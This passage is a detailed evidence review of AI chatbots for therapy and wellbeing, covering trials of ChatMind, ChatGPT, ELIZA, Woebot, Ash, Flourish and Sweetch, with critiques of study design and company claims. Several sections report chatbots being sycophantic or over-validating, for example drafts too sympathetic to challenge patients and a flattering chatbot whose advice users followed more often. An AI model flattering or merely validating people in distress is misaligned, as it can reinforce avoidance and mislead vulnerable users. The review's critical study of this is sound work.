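AI can also draft messages for a therapist to check. In internet-based CBT, patients work through online lessons and send written questions, which therapists spend a lot of time answering. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) wrote five fictional messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that other diagnoses do not explain well. Experienced therapists answered each message, and so did Llama 3.1, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The team always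 used the model's first attempt.

Fifty-four clinicians rated the replies without knowing their source. On a five-point scale, the model averaged 4.00 for overall quality and the therapists 3.96. The model scored a little higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and about the same for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). The clinicians were more critical in their written comments, often describing the model's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes as so sympathetic that they failed to challenge the patient. Failing to challenge is a fault in CBT. For example, a patient who avoids exercise for fear of symptoms may need encouragement to try some, and a purely comforting reply can reinforce the avoidance. Only 30 of the 54 clinicians wrote comments, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

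The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Limbic's raters may also have been able to tell the two apart, so blinding them probably reduced bias but didn't remove it. Separately, patients may value a message less once they learn that an AI wrote it.

A therapist took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply, so good AI drafts could save a lot of work. But Lamm and colleagues cite a study of AI drafting in another medical setting which found that it didn't reduce the time spent per message, because clinicians still had to read and correct each draft.

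### ChatGPT and ELIZA as comparison groups

Comparing an app with another chatbot, rather than a workbook, can show whether the app's therapeutic design matters. Kuta and colleagues, based mainly at Palacký University Olomouc in the Czech Republic, compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ChatGPT. Their trial enrolled 185 people, and they analysed data from 147: 44 in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 who only filled in questionnaires.

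ChatMind follows solution-focused brief therapy, which focuses on what the client wants to change and a small first step towards it. Its users were supposed to complete nine sessions in three weeks. The ChatGPT group was supposed to have nine conversations of at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, treating ChatGPT as a therapy chatbot. The trial therefore tested ChatGPT as a deliberate substitute for therapy, with emailed reminders twice a week, rather than as most people use it.

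PHQ-9 depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than with questionnaires alone. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points. Neither had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression.

The next table shows these results alongside those of the Therabot and Limbic trials. The participants differed, so the exact size of the benefit is not comparable across trials, but it is much smaller wherever the comparison group had something to do.

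| App | Comparison group | Length | Extra fall in PHQ-9 score with the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.50 points |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 3 weeks | 2.67 points |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.19 points |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | None |

The Czech result is the least certain of these. Kuta and colleagues planned a sample that could reliably detect only a very large effect, and the confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from a moderate advantage for ChatMind to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT. Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% did not complete the final survey, but drop-out is 52% in one of its tables. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind users needed a promotional code for access and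 had to follow a fixed format.

Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, although researchers with no link to the company analysed the data. That conflict of interest would tend to favour ChatMind, so it is unlikely to explain why the app failed to beat ChatGPT. The most reasonable conclusion for now is that developers need to show that a therapy app works better than a general chatbot, and that ChatMind's developers have not done so. The trial recorded no safety incidents, but it was far too small to compare the two chatbots on rare harms. Avoiding such harms may be a better reason than effectiveness to prefer a purpose-built app.

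An older trial, *Can robots do therapy?* (2023) by Laura Eltahawy and colleagues, seems to show that users of ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, improved more than users of the therapy app Woebot. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reported the trial. The researchers recruited 120 students with self-reported anxiety or depression, but only 65 completed the study. For two weeks, 18 of them used Woebot, 18 used ELIZA, 15 kept a journal in an app called Daylio and 14 read educational material about depression.

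The main analysis found no difference between any of the groups. The claim about ELIZA comes from a secondary analysis that looked at each group separately. ELIZA's users improved significantly on all four measures (depression, anxiety, positive mood and negative mood), while Woebot's improved significantly only on anxiety. This does not show that ELIZA worked better, because groups with nearly the same improvement can fall on either side of the threshold for statistical significance. If one group of 18 improves by 3 points and another by 2.5, only the first change may be significant.

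The trial also cannot show whether Woebot and ELIZA are equally good, because with 18 people in each group it would miss all but a large difference. It is too small to support Mad in America's suggestion that AI hype may be duping the public. Woebot also used scripts, so the trial did not test a language model. The trial's lasting value is its choice of comparisons. Eltahawy and colleagues argue that companies should stop using trials that compare a chatbot with no treatment to market it as equivalent to psychotherapy, and the newer trials support their argument.

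### What the pooled evidence can add

Meta-analyses put the average effect of therapy chatbots at about 0.3, but they combine trials with very different comparison groups. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot adds for someone who would otherwise use a workbook or ChatGPT. Judging by the evidence from Limbic and ChatMind, that added benefit may be close to zero for depression. The 0.3 estimate is more relevant to someone who would otherwise do nothing.

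The average also comes largely from studies of older technology. *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review from the American Psychoanalytic Association, notes that most of the chatbots researchers have studied follow CBT scripts. Kuta and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier meta-analyses. One from 2023 mostly covered programs that select prewritten replies, and one from 2025 on young people included only three studies of generative chatbots.

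Research on general-purpose models is further behind. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies from a search that ran to March 2026. Of these, 37 tested a model on invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing records, and only seven collected new data from people as they interacted with a model. Only screening and diagnosis had enough comparable results to pool, so the review gives no average effect on patients' symptoms. It also excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use these chatbots.

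There are far more products than good trials. Kuta and colleagues cite a count of at least 41 mental health chatbots on the market in 2019, before language models made them much easier to build. One obstacle is that active comparisons require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.2 between two groups, a simple trial needs about 390 people in each, even if nobody drops out. Limbic's trial was fairly close to that size, and ChatMind's was about a tenth of it. Larger trials are possible. PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes one that divided distressed students into three roughly equal groups and gave 336 of them an AI platform called Kai for 12 weeks. Kai combines a chatbot with journaling, short exercises and human help in a crisis, so a benefit from the package would not show that the chatbot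 was responsible.

Very little is known about how long any benefit lasts. The ELIZA trial ended after two weeks, ChatMind's after three and Limbic's after six, and none of them measured symptoms again afterwards. Therabot's participants kept their app until the final measurement at eight weeks. Depression often returns months after it lifts, and CBT is supposed to teach people skills they can use when it does. To find out whether an app teaches such skills, researchers would need to follow its users for a year or so, including those who have deleted it.

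## Ash: a therapy app released to the public before a controlled trial

Ash is a free emotional support chatbot that Slingshot AI, a New York company, released to the public in July 2025. The company's main study followed users for up to a year, far longer than the trials of Therabot, Limbic Care and ChatMind, but it had no comparison group. On average, depression and anxiety fell substantially, but the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responding.

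### From "therapy" to "wellbeing"

Slingshot AI's launch announcement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, describes three stages of training. First, a model learned from a large collection of behavioural health data covering dozens of styles of therapy. Slingshot's clinical team then fine-tuned it to judge when to challenge a user, stay silent or end a conversation. Finally, the company used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, based on immediate and longer-term signals from users' conversations. The announcement doesn't specify these signals, which matters because a model rewarded for pleasing users in the moment can become sycophantic.

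*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint on the company's study, reports that Ash was trained on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, with permission from the people receiving care. Slingshot calls the result a foundation model for psychology, but its developers started from an existing general-purpose language model, as Therabot's did. Bryan Kim, a partner at a16z, one of Slingshot's investors, told Tech Brew (2025) that collecting such data is much harder than lightly retraining someone else's model. The data may be an advantage, but the study did not compare Ash with the model it started from, so it cannot show how much the data helped.

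At launch, Slingshot AI called Ash "the first AI designed for therapy" and promised users a "therapeutic journey". The company had raised $93 million, and 50,000 people had tried a test version. In later slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, it called Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. The slides include a statement from the app's website that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. They also show Ash answering "I'm not a therapist!" when a user asks whether it can act like one. The App Store listing says Ash is for adults, "sometimes makes things up" and is not for use in a crisis.

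People may still use Ash as therapy, however it is labelled. *AI therapy chatbots on the rise, but are they safe to use?* (Metz, 2025) describes a woman in rural Georgia who had entered a mental health facility after having suicidal thoughts. When she left, her doctors recommended a psychotherapist, but she was wary of therapy after bad experiences, and her husband suggested Ash.

### A year of questionnaires

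Slingshot ran the study with researchers at New York University and the University of Washington. The team recruited US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and reviewed 1,808 user records. It removed 563 as possibly fraudulent, and another 400 people declined or had technical problems. Of the remaining 845, 299 met the entry criteria, which included a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 and at least one completed follow-up questionnaire. The team excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe substance use disorders or active suicidal thoughts. Women made up 82% of the participants.

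| | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 299 | 217 | 159 | 197 | 185 |
| Average PHQ-9 score | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Average GAD-7 score | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

By week 10, depression had fallen by d = 0.93 and anxiety by d = 0.79. Both are before-and-after changes, not differences between groups. Participants also felt less lonely and reported more social contact. In the preprint, the average number of people participants could depend on rose by 0.34, from 1.85 to 2.19. In its slides for the FDA, Slingshot described the social gains as "one new relationship they could rely on" within ten weeks.

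The improvement lasted much longer than people's use of the app. Participants sent an average of 82 messages a week in the first six weeks, but only 106 of them used Ash in the second half of the year. At least 79 of the 185 people who answered the final questionnaire had therefore not used it for about six months. Ash may have taught them something that lasted, or they may have been going through a bad spell that passed on its own.

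The safety results are encouraging for this group. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and clinicians confirmed that it handled them all correctly. The team also checked a random 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. The software could still have missed up to about 19 crises across the whole study, because the team checked only a sample. In a separate test with the safety software switched off, the model's replies to ten clinical prompts passed 87.7% of the time.

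The study excluded many people with serious mental health problems, who are at greatest risk, and Hull and colleagues say that it cannot support conclusions about them. But according to ClearHealthCosts (2026), Slingshot said the study showed that Ash would not lead these people astray.

### A good average and a majority who do not respond

The average score can improve a lot even if most users improve only slightly. Suppose that 57 of 100 users improve by 2 points on the PHQ-9, 37 by 9 points and 6 by 12. The average improvement is about 5.2 points, the same as Ash's users had in ten weeks. In this invented example, most users notice little change, although the average user seems to have gone from moderately severe depression to the edge of the mild range.

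Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to group people by how their depression, anxiety, social support and activity scores changed over time. The best fit was three groups: 57.2% non-responding, 37.1% improving and 5.7% improving rapidly. All three had started with similar symptoms. The non-responding group followed the flattest of the three typical paths, so some people in it may have improved a little.

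The week 10 effect sizes also come from only the 159 people who answered that questionnaire, while the model classified all 299 participants. If people who weren't improving were more likely to stop answering, the effect sizes would overstate the average improvement across the whole group.

The preprint's summary links greater use of Ash to better outcomes, but its detailed results show this only for the two groups that improved. Among non-responders, heavier use was associated with slightly worse changes in depression scores, about 0.8 points per standard deviation of use. People may have used Ash more in their worst weeks, so this doesn't show that Ash harmed them. But it is a reason for companies not to treat heavy use as a sign that an app is working.

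### How the preprint changed

The first version of the preprint appeared in November 2025, and the latest followed in September 2026.

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 305 | 299 |
| Longest follow-up | 10 weeks | 12 months |
| Fall in depression by week 10 | d = 0.93 | d = 0.93 |
| Fall in anxiety by week 10 | d = 0.79 | d = 0.79 |
| Non-responding | 48.2% | 57.2% |
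| Improving | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Improving rapidly | 9.5% | 5.7% |

The effect sizes stayed the same, but the share of participants classed as non-responders rose from 48% to 57%. The newer model includes the questionnaires at six and twelve months and allows for the possibility that people stopped answering because they were not improving. Either change could have moved people between groups. The size of each group therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices, and neither percentage is an exact failure rate.

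The paper's claims also became more modest. The first version described Ash as safe and "therapeutically responsive", and suggested that effects specific to AI might have contributed to the results. It also said Ash's effect sizes were somewhat larger than the 0.61 and 0.54 that a meta-analysis found for psychotherapy. This was misleading because the psychotherapy figures are differences between treated and untreated groups. The latest version mainly claims that the approach is feasible, which the study supports.

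### Regression to the mean

People with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme score usually reflects a temporary bad period as well as the person's normal state.

A single-arm study can show improvement even when nobody's usual state has changed. Suppose 100 people each have an equal chance of scoring 15 or 9 on the PHQ-9 on any given day, so everyone's long-run average is 12. A study that admits only people who score 10 or more would take the 50 or so who score 15 that day. Two weeks later, about half of them would score 15 and half would score 9, for an average of 12. With a standard deviation of 5, the study would report this 3-point improvement as d = 0.6.

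The Ash study had a similar cut-off, and many of its participants had probably signed up when they felt worse than usual. Of the participants, 24% were also in psychotherapy and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect may explain some of the improvement, but they argue that Ash's users improved by more than the 16% they cite for control groups in psychotherapy trials. They also cite a 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission, but that rate excludes the many people who improve but are still depressed.

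Therabot's waitlist group is a more useful comparison, though still a rough one. Its members were also US adults recruited through Meta, and they probably began with almost the same average PHQ-9 score as Ash's users. Their average fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks without any chatbot, compared with 5.2 points in ten weeks for Ash's users. If Ash's users would have improved as much on their own, the app accounted for only about one point of their improvement. The two groups may have differed in ways that affected how much they improved, so the app's true effect could be much larger, or zero.

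Drop-out adds to the uncertainty, because nearly half the participants did not answer at week 10. If none of them had improved, the average fall in depression scores across all 299 people would have been about 2.8 points instead of 5.2. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people's last recorded scores did not clearly predict who would stop answering. But nobody knows how the people who stopped felt afterward, and the entry rules had already excluded anyone who never completed a follow-up.

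A randomised control group would make it much clearer whether Ash improves people's scores, because regression to the mean, natural recovery and outside treatment would affect both groups about equally. If the comparison group used ChatGPT, the trial would also test whether Ash's special training makes it more effective. Even in a randomised trial, people could drop out of one group faster than the other, so the researchers would need to keep collecting scores from people who had stopped using the app.

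### The argument over real-world evidence

Hull and colleagues present their study as a complement to randomised trials. In a trial, researchers often tell people how much to use an app, whereas Ash's users could use it as much as they liked. Real-world studies can also run for longer and keep up with an app that changes every few months. These are good reasons to collect such data, and a short trial would have missed the sharp fall in use after six weeks. But the study was less natural than "real-world" suggests, since the team chose 299 people from 1,808 records and asked them to fill in regular questionnaires.

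*Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study* also values the study for what it shows about use and safety, but says that the first version could not establish that Ash caused the improvement. The piece appeared in the Hemingway Report, a newsletter whose author discloses consulting for Slingshot. Aguilar (2025), who covers health technology for STAT, reported that the study had landed "with a thud" and that makers of therapy chatbots still have to convince critics that their products are safe and effective.

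Slingshot's later studies have the same gap. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed new users for four weeks and included only people who completed the first and last questionnaires, so it left out anyone who had given up. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) found that active users reported better mental and physical health than people who had registered but not become active. The paper notes that this does not show cause and effect, since people chose whether to use the app.

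Three of the main study's five authors have ties to Slingshot. Derrick Hull and Caitlin Stamatis work for the company, and Patricia Areán was on the advisory board it announced at launch. The data could still be sound, and the preprint does report unflattering results. Slingshot could probably have run a randomised trial before launch, since it had 50,000 test users and $93 million, and the Dartmouth team had already shown that such a trial of a generative chatbot was possible with 210 people. A waitlist trial is harder now, because anyone in the comparison group can download Ash for free.

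Users' comments also raise doubts about Slingshot's launch claim that Ash, unlike some assistants, doesn't just tell people what they want to hear. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) reports that some users who preferred ordinary therapy found Ash too positive or repetitive, and one complained that it brought up old problems as if they were current. In the NYU study, Ash expressed empathy or validation in 97% of conversation segments and helped people rethink a thought in 46%. Validation isn't the same as agreement, and therapists use it constantly, but validation this frequent could make Ash seem relentlessly encouraging to some people.

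### Withdrawal from the United Kingdom

In January 2026, Slingshot told its British users that Ash would no longer be available. *Slingshot AI*, an online company profile, says that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had indicated that Ash might need to be classified as a device. The profile is a weak source for what the regulator said, but it is consistent with *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT* (Aguilar, 2026), which reported that the company was worried about breaking the rules. Aguilar added that the UK gives companies little room to avoid device regulation by calling a product a wellness app.

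Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health says that Slingshot withdrew because of regulatory ambiguity, not a safety failure, after months of talks with regulators. Slingshot's chief executive, Daniel Cahn, told users, "There isn't a clear regulatory pathway for wellbeing products like ours". The company's marketing probably added to its regulatory difficulties. Ash arrived in Britain in July 2025, the same month Slingshot launched it as an AI designed for therapy, and it is difficult to argue that a product sold as therapy has no medical purpose.

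Coder and Slingshot also complain that regulators scrutinize purpose-built apps, whose makers invest in safety tests, but not general-purpose chatbots, which people use for the same problems. Slingshot had already made this argument in Illinois, where it blocked access to Ash and blamed "misguided legislation" (Fortune, 2025).

The complaint is partly right. ChatGPT remained available in Britain after Ash left, and someone in distress could use it in much the same way. But general-purpose AI companies face the same obstacle when they sell a health product. That same month, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on patient records, from the UK and the EU until it had met further requirements. Whether these rules apply seems to depend on what a company says its product is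 for. That test is practical to enforce, but it doesn't cover many of the ways people use chatbots.

Slingshot's strongest evidence against the withdrawal is *Generic AI or Nothing*, a survey of 393 British adults who had recently used Ash. After the withdrawal, 27% relied mainly on general-purpose AI, 26% had no support, and only 13% had moved to professional care. Sixty percent said their access to support had got worse.

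The survey cannot show that they became more depressed or anxious, because it had no comparison group and people who missed the app may have been more likely to respond. It is also unclear how much people lost by switching to ChatGPT. ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind in the small Czech trial, but nobody has yet compared it with Ash. The 26% left with nothing are a more serious concern, if Ash was helping them.

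## Flourish: AI coaching for people who are not seeking treatment

Flourish is a wellbeing app built around Sunnie, a chatbot coach that talks with users about their day and suggests short exercises. Its developers want to keep people well, whereas the trials of Therabot, Limbic Care and Ash recruited people who already had symptoms. In a six-week randomised trial, students given the app ended up in slightly better moods than students on a waitlist, but the app had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

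### Six weeks at three colleges

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish on 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a two-year community college. Nearly four in five were women. The students joined through psychology courses and a campus research scheme, and earned course credit for completing surveys. The team randomly assigned them to the app or to a waitlist with only the usual campus support, and asked the app group to use Flourish at least two days a week during the autumn term of 2024.

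Each session starts with a question about the user's mood. Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini during the trial, discusses the answer and then recommends an activity, such as a breathing exercise, a journal entry or complimenting someone. The app rewards use with badges and streaks, and a weekly report summarises the user's moods.

The table shows average scores for the six outcomes on which the app group did significantly better.

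| Outcome (range of scores) | App, start to week 6 | Waitlist, start to week 6 | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (0 to 36) | 18.93 to 19.38 | 18.48 to 17.21 | 1.72 |
| Loneliness (3 to 9, lower is better) | 5.58 to 5.10 | 5.60 to 5.40 | −0.28 |
| Belonging on campus (0 to 10) | 5.64 to 6.11 | 5.61 to 5.68 | 0.40 |
| Resilience (6 to 30) | 18.67 to 19.31 | 19.04 to 18.73 | 0.95 |
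| Mindfulness (0 to 30) | 15.23 to 14.99 | 15.41 to 13.67 | 1.50 |
| Flourishing, a broad wellbeing score (8 to 56) | 44.59 to 44.92 | 44.97 to 44.34 | 0.96 |

These effects are small. The published effect size for positive mood at week six is d = 0.33, but it falls to about 0.26 after allowing for the app group's slightly higher starting score. Dividing the other differences by the spread of scores gives effect sizes of roughly 0.15 to 0.25. Neither negative mood nor students' confidence in their academic ability improved relative to the waitlist.

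Some of the six results could be due to chance. The team tested twelve outcomes, and the p-values for the six successes all lie between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the app did nothing. A strict correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the six is that low. Still, chance alone would not usually produce six successes out of twelve, so a small benefit seems more likely than none.

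Drop-out was moderate and similar in the two groups. At week six, 74% of the app group and 70% of the waitlist group answered the survey, and 66% of all students answered all four surveys. The figures on use are less reliable because students copied them from the app. Cachia and colleagues report an average of 3.49 days of use a week, but their two-week counts work out to about 2.6. Only 43% of the app group met the two-day minimum throughout.

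Cachia and colleagues accept that a waitlist comparison cannot rule out the effect of students' expectations. They point to written comments from the app's users, 58% of which described better overall wellbeing, but expectations could have influenced those too.

Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three authors, who ran recruitment and data collection, have no such ties. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

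### Raising wellbeing and preventing a decline

An app's users can end up better off than a comparison group because their scores rise, which Cachia and colleagues call boosting, or because their scores hold steady while the comparison group's fall, which they call buffering. Students' wellbeing may well fall during a term as exams and deadlines arrive, so a trial like this one can show both effects.

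Belonging is a fairly clear case of boosting, because it rose in the app group and barely changed in the waitlist group. Mindfulness is the clearest case of buffering, because it fell by 1.74 points in the waitlist group and by only 0.24 in the app group. Positive mood shows both effects, but about three quarters of the difference between the groups came from the waitlist group's decline.

Buffering is hard for users to notice. A student whose mindfulness score stayed at about 15 all term could reasonably conclude that the app had done nothing. Researchers would conclude the same from a study without a control group. A stressful term could make an app look worse than it was, whereas natural recovery could make the app in the Ash study look better.

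The labels "boosting" and "buffering" are less certain than the differences between the groups. The team chose between them by checking whether each group's own scores had changed significantly, which is the same weak basis as the claim that ELIZA outperformed Woebot. Positive mood as a whole did not change significantly within either group, even though the two groups clearly differed by week six.

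### Further trials and the company's marketing

*An AI-Powered Positive Psychology App for Student Well-Being* (Holland, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a small gain in positive mood over two weeks among 59 community college students. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to the app or the comparison group, and with only eight classrooms, differences between classes could explain the result.

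A much larger trial may give a more precise answer. Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing*, a trial registration, describes a plan to enrol 2,500 students in three groups. One group gets the app, another uses it with a friend, and the third gets the usual campus support plus directions to outside mental health resources. A copy of the registration, Tundra Space's *A Multi-Institutional Longitudinal Randomized Controlled Trial of Student Well-Being*, listed the completion date as May 2026. The third group's treatment is close to a waitlist, so this trial cannot show whether Sunnie helps more than a workbook would. A smaller trial, Flourish Science's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study*, could show this, but the registry listed it as not yet enrolling. About 100 of its 200 students would read mental health materials each week and think about how to apply them, with a follow-up three months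 later.

Flourish's marketing already reaches people the trial did not study. The App Store listing is aimed partly at anyone seeking support for stress or anxiety, and quotes a user who calls the app "like therapy, but on my own terms". In May 2026, Flourish Science listed "post-crisis recovery" among the purposes of its work with universities, healthcare organisations and employers. The trial offers no evidence for that use, and anxiety and stress did not improve among students using Flourish relative to the waitlist.

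### Chatting compared with journaling

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, gave the comparison group more to do but measured only momentary mood. In one group, 334 people each had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on topics drawn at random from a list of twelve, such as gratitude, regret and hurt feelings. The other 193 people wrote journal entries on all twelve topics, spending about a minute on each. After each conversation or entry, participants rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

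On nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after chatting than after journaling, and the gap was largest for negative topics. To find out why, the team had a language model score the tone of every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was usually more positive. On negative topics, users' messages also became more positive as the conversation went on.

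Heffner and colleagues then predicted happiness from "sentiment prediction errors", the tone of a person's message minus the expected tone. The expected tone is a neutral 5 for the first message and the first message's score for later ones. If someone's first message about hurt feelings scores 2 and the last scores 6, the first error is 2 − 5 = −3 and the last is 6 − 2 = +4. The model uses a weighted sum of these errors. The first and last errors both predicted happiness, while the evidence for the middle ones was weaker.

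This is consistent with the chatbot gradually cheering people up, but it doesn't prove it, because people who feel better for any reason also write more cheerfully. Journal entries averaged only twelve words, so participants rated their mood just after recalling something painful, with little time to work through it, while chatbot users had about five minutes. The study therefore shows little about journaling as people normally practise it. It also didn't test whether the better mood lasted. Three of the seven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells chatbots.

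*GenAI-DBT*, a pilot by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) with 45 university students, also measured the tone of users' messages. Its chatbot taught mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which trains people to manage strong emotions. Tone improved more with this chatbot than with a general-purpose one (d = 0.99). Students kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the skills chatbot, 53% with a static web page and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. In the ChatMind trial, by contrast, the ChatGPT group completed more of its sessions. Both trials were small, and neither shows whether people stick with purpose-built chatbots for longer. Ye and colleagues say their findings do not establish clinical efficacy.

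### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and followed them for two to three weeks. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete steps and whether it had personal details about the user. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up.

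Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share in the personal-problem group from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones, which is worrying if the advice is bad.

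Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so any extra benefit from the advice was probably tiny. People did slightly better when the AI had access to their personal details than when it gave advice without them, but no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

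The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot directly show whether both kinds of conversation helped. But a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level in both groups. Two of the ten authors list Limbic affiliations, which would be more concerning if the results had favoured AI advice.

The trial found little sign of harm. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the clinical range on short depression or anxiety questionnaires. A separate model screened the chatbot's replies and blocked potentially harmful ones that 22 participants would otherwise have seen. Ordinary chatbots may lack this filter, and a trial of one conversation cannot measure the effects of months of heavy use.

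People can like advice, follow it and be no better off weeks later. Suppose Sam, still worried about the manager's message, asks a chatbot for help. It suggests asking what the meeting is about. Sam does so, learns that it concerns the project and has a much better evening. Sam could truthfully report that the advice was good and made a difference. But the meeting would have settled the worry the next day anyway, so three weeks later Sam feels the same as Sam would have without the chatbot.

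The trial's results are consistent with this. People who followed the advice rated it about one point more helpful on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and their wellbeing improved more. The same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any sensible suggestion may help a little, or people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

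People may also approve of advice for reasons unrelated to its effects. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How useful people found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Familiarity may therefore improve an app's ratings even if the advice stays the same. Cheng, who studies sycophancy, told Stanford University (2026) that flattering advice could weaken people's social skills by making friction with others too easy to avoid.

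Flourish, by contrast, gave its users six weeks of repeated practice, which may be why their moods improved relative to the comparison group. But the comparison group was made up of waitlisted students who had no chatbot. If they had spent a few minutes a week chatting with ChatGPT about their hobbies, the app's small advantage might have disappeared.

### An AI coach for diabetes prevention that was not a chatbot

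A coaching app can also produce good results even if people don't like it much. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared an app called Sweetch with human coaching. The researchers recruited 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the level for diabetes). They referred half to the app and half to remote group sessions with a human coach, both for a year.

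To succeed, participants had to avoid developing diabetes and meet one of three targets: losing at least 5% of their weight, losing at least 4% and exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c, a blood measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by at least 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with human coaching. The team had decided in advance to call the app "noninferior" if the confidence limit for how much worse it might be was below 15 percentage points. The limit was 8.2 points.

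Sweetch, the app in this trial, used reinforcement learning to choose which push notifications to send, so the trial provides no evidence about language models as coaches. If a person tends to walk after a lunchtime reminder, for example, the algorithm can learn to send more of them. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) describes the app as drawing on weight, meals, location, movement and the user's calendar, and mentions no language model. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that the app did not attempt to simulate conversation. The trial began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

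Sweetch's main advantage was convenience. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that 93.4% of the app group started their programme and 63.9% completed it, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% of the group with human coaches. But people still preferred human coaching, which scored higher on every aspect of acceptability. According to EMJ, 46.5% of the app group would rather have had a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app.

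The benefit may have come from parts of the app other than the AI. Among 128 users who answered a survey at the end of the year, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and nearly half said the same about weight tracking. Only 29% said this about the push notifications, the main AI feature. Lalani and colleagues conclude that the AI's contribution is uncertain. A third group given only the scale and a tracking app would have helped to measure it.

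The most frequent users were also more likely to meet the target. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* reports a similar link between heavier chatbot use and greater physical activity. As with Limbic's heavier users, motivation may explain both links, or early success may have encouraged people to continue.

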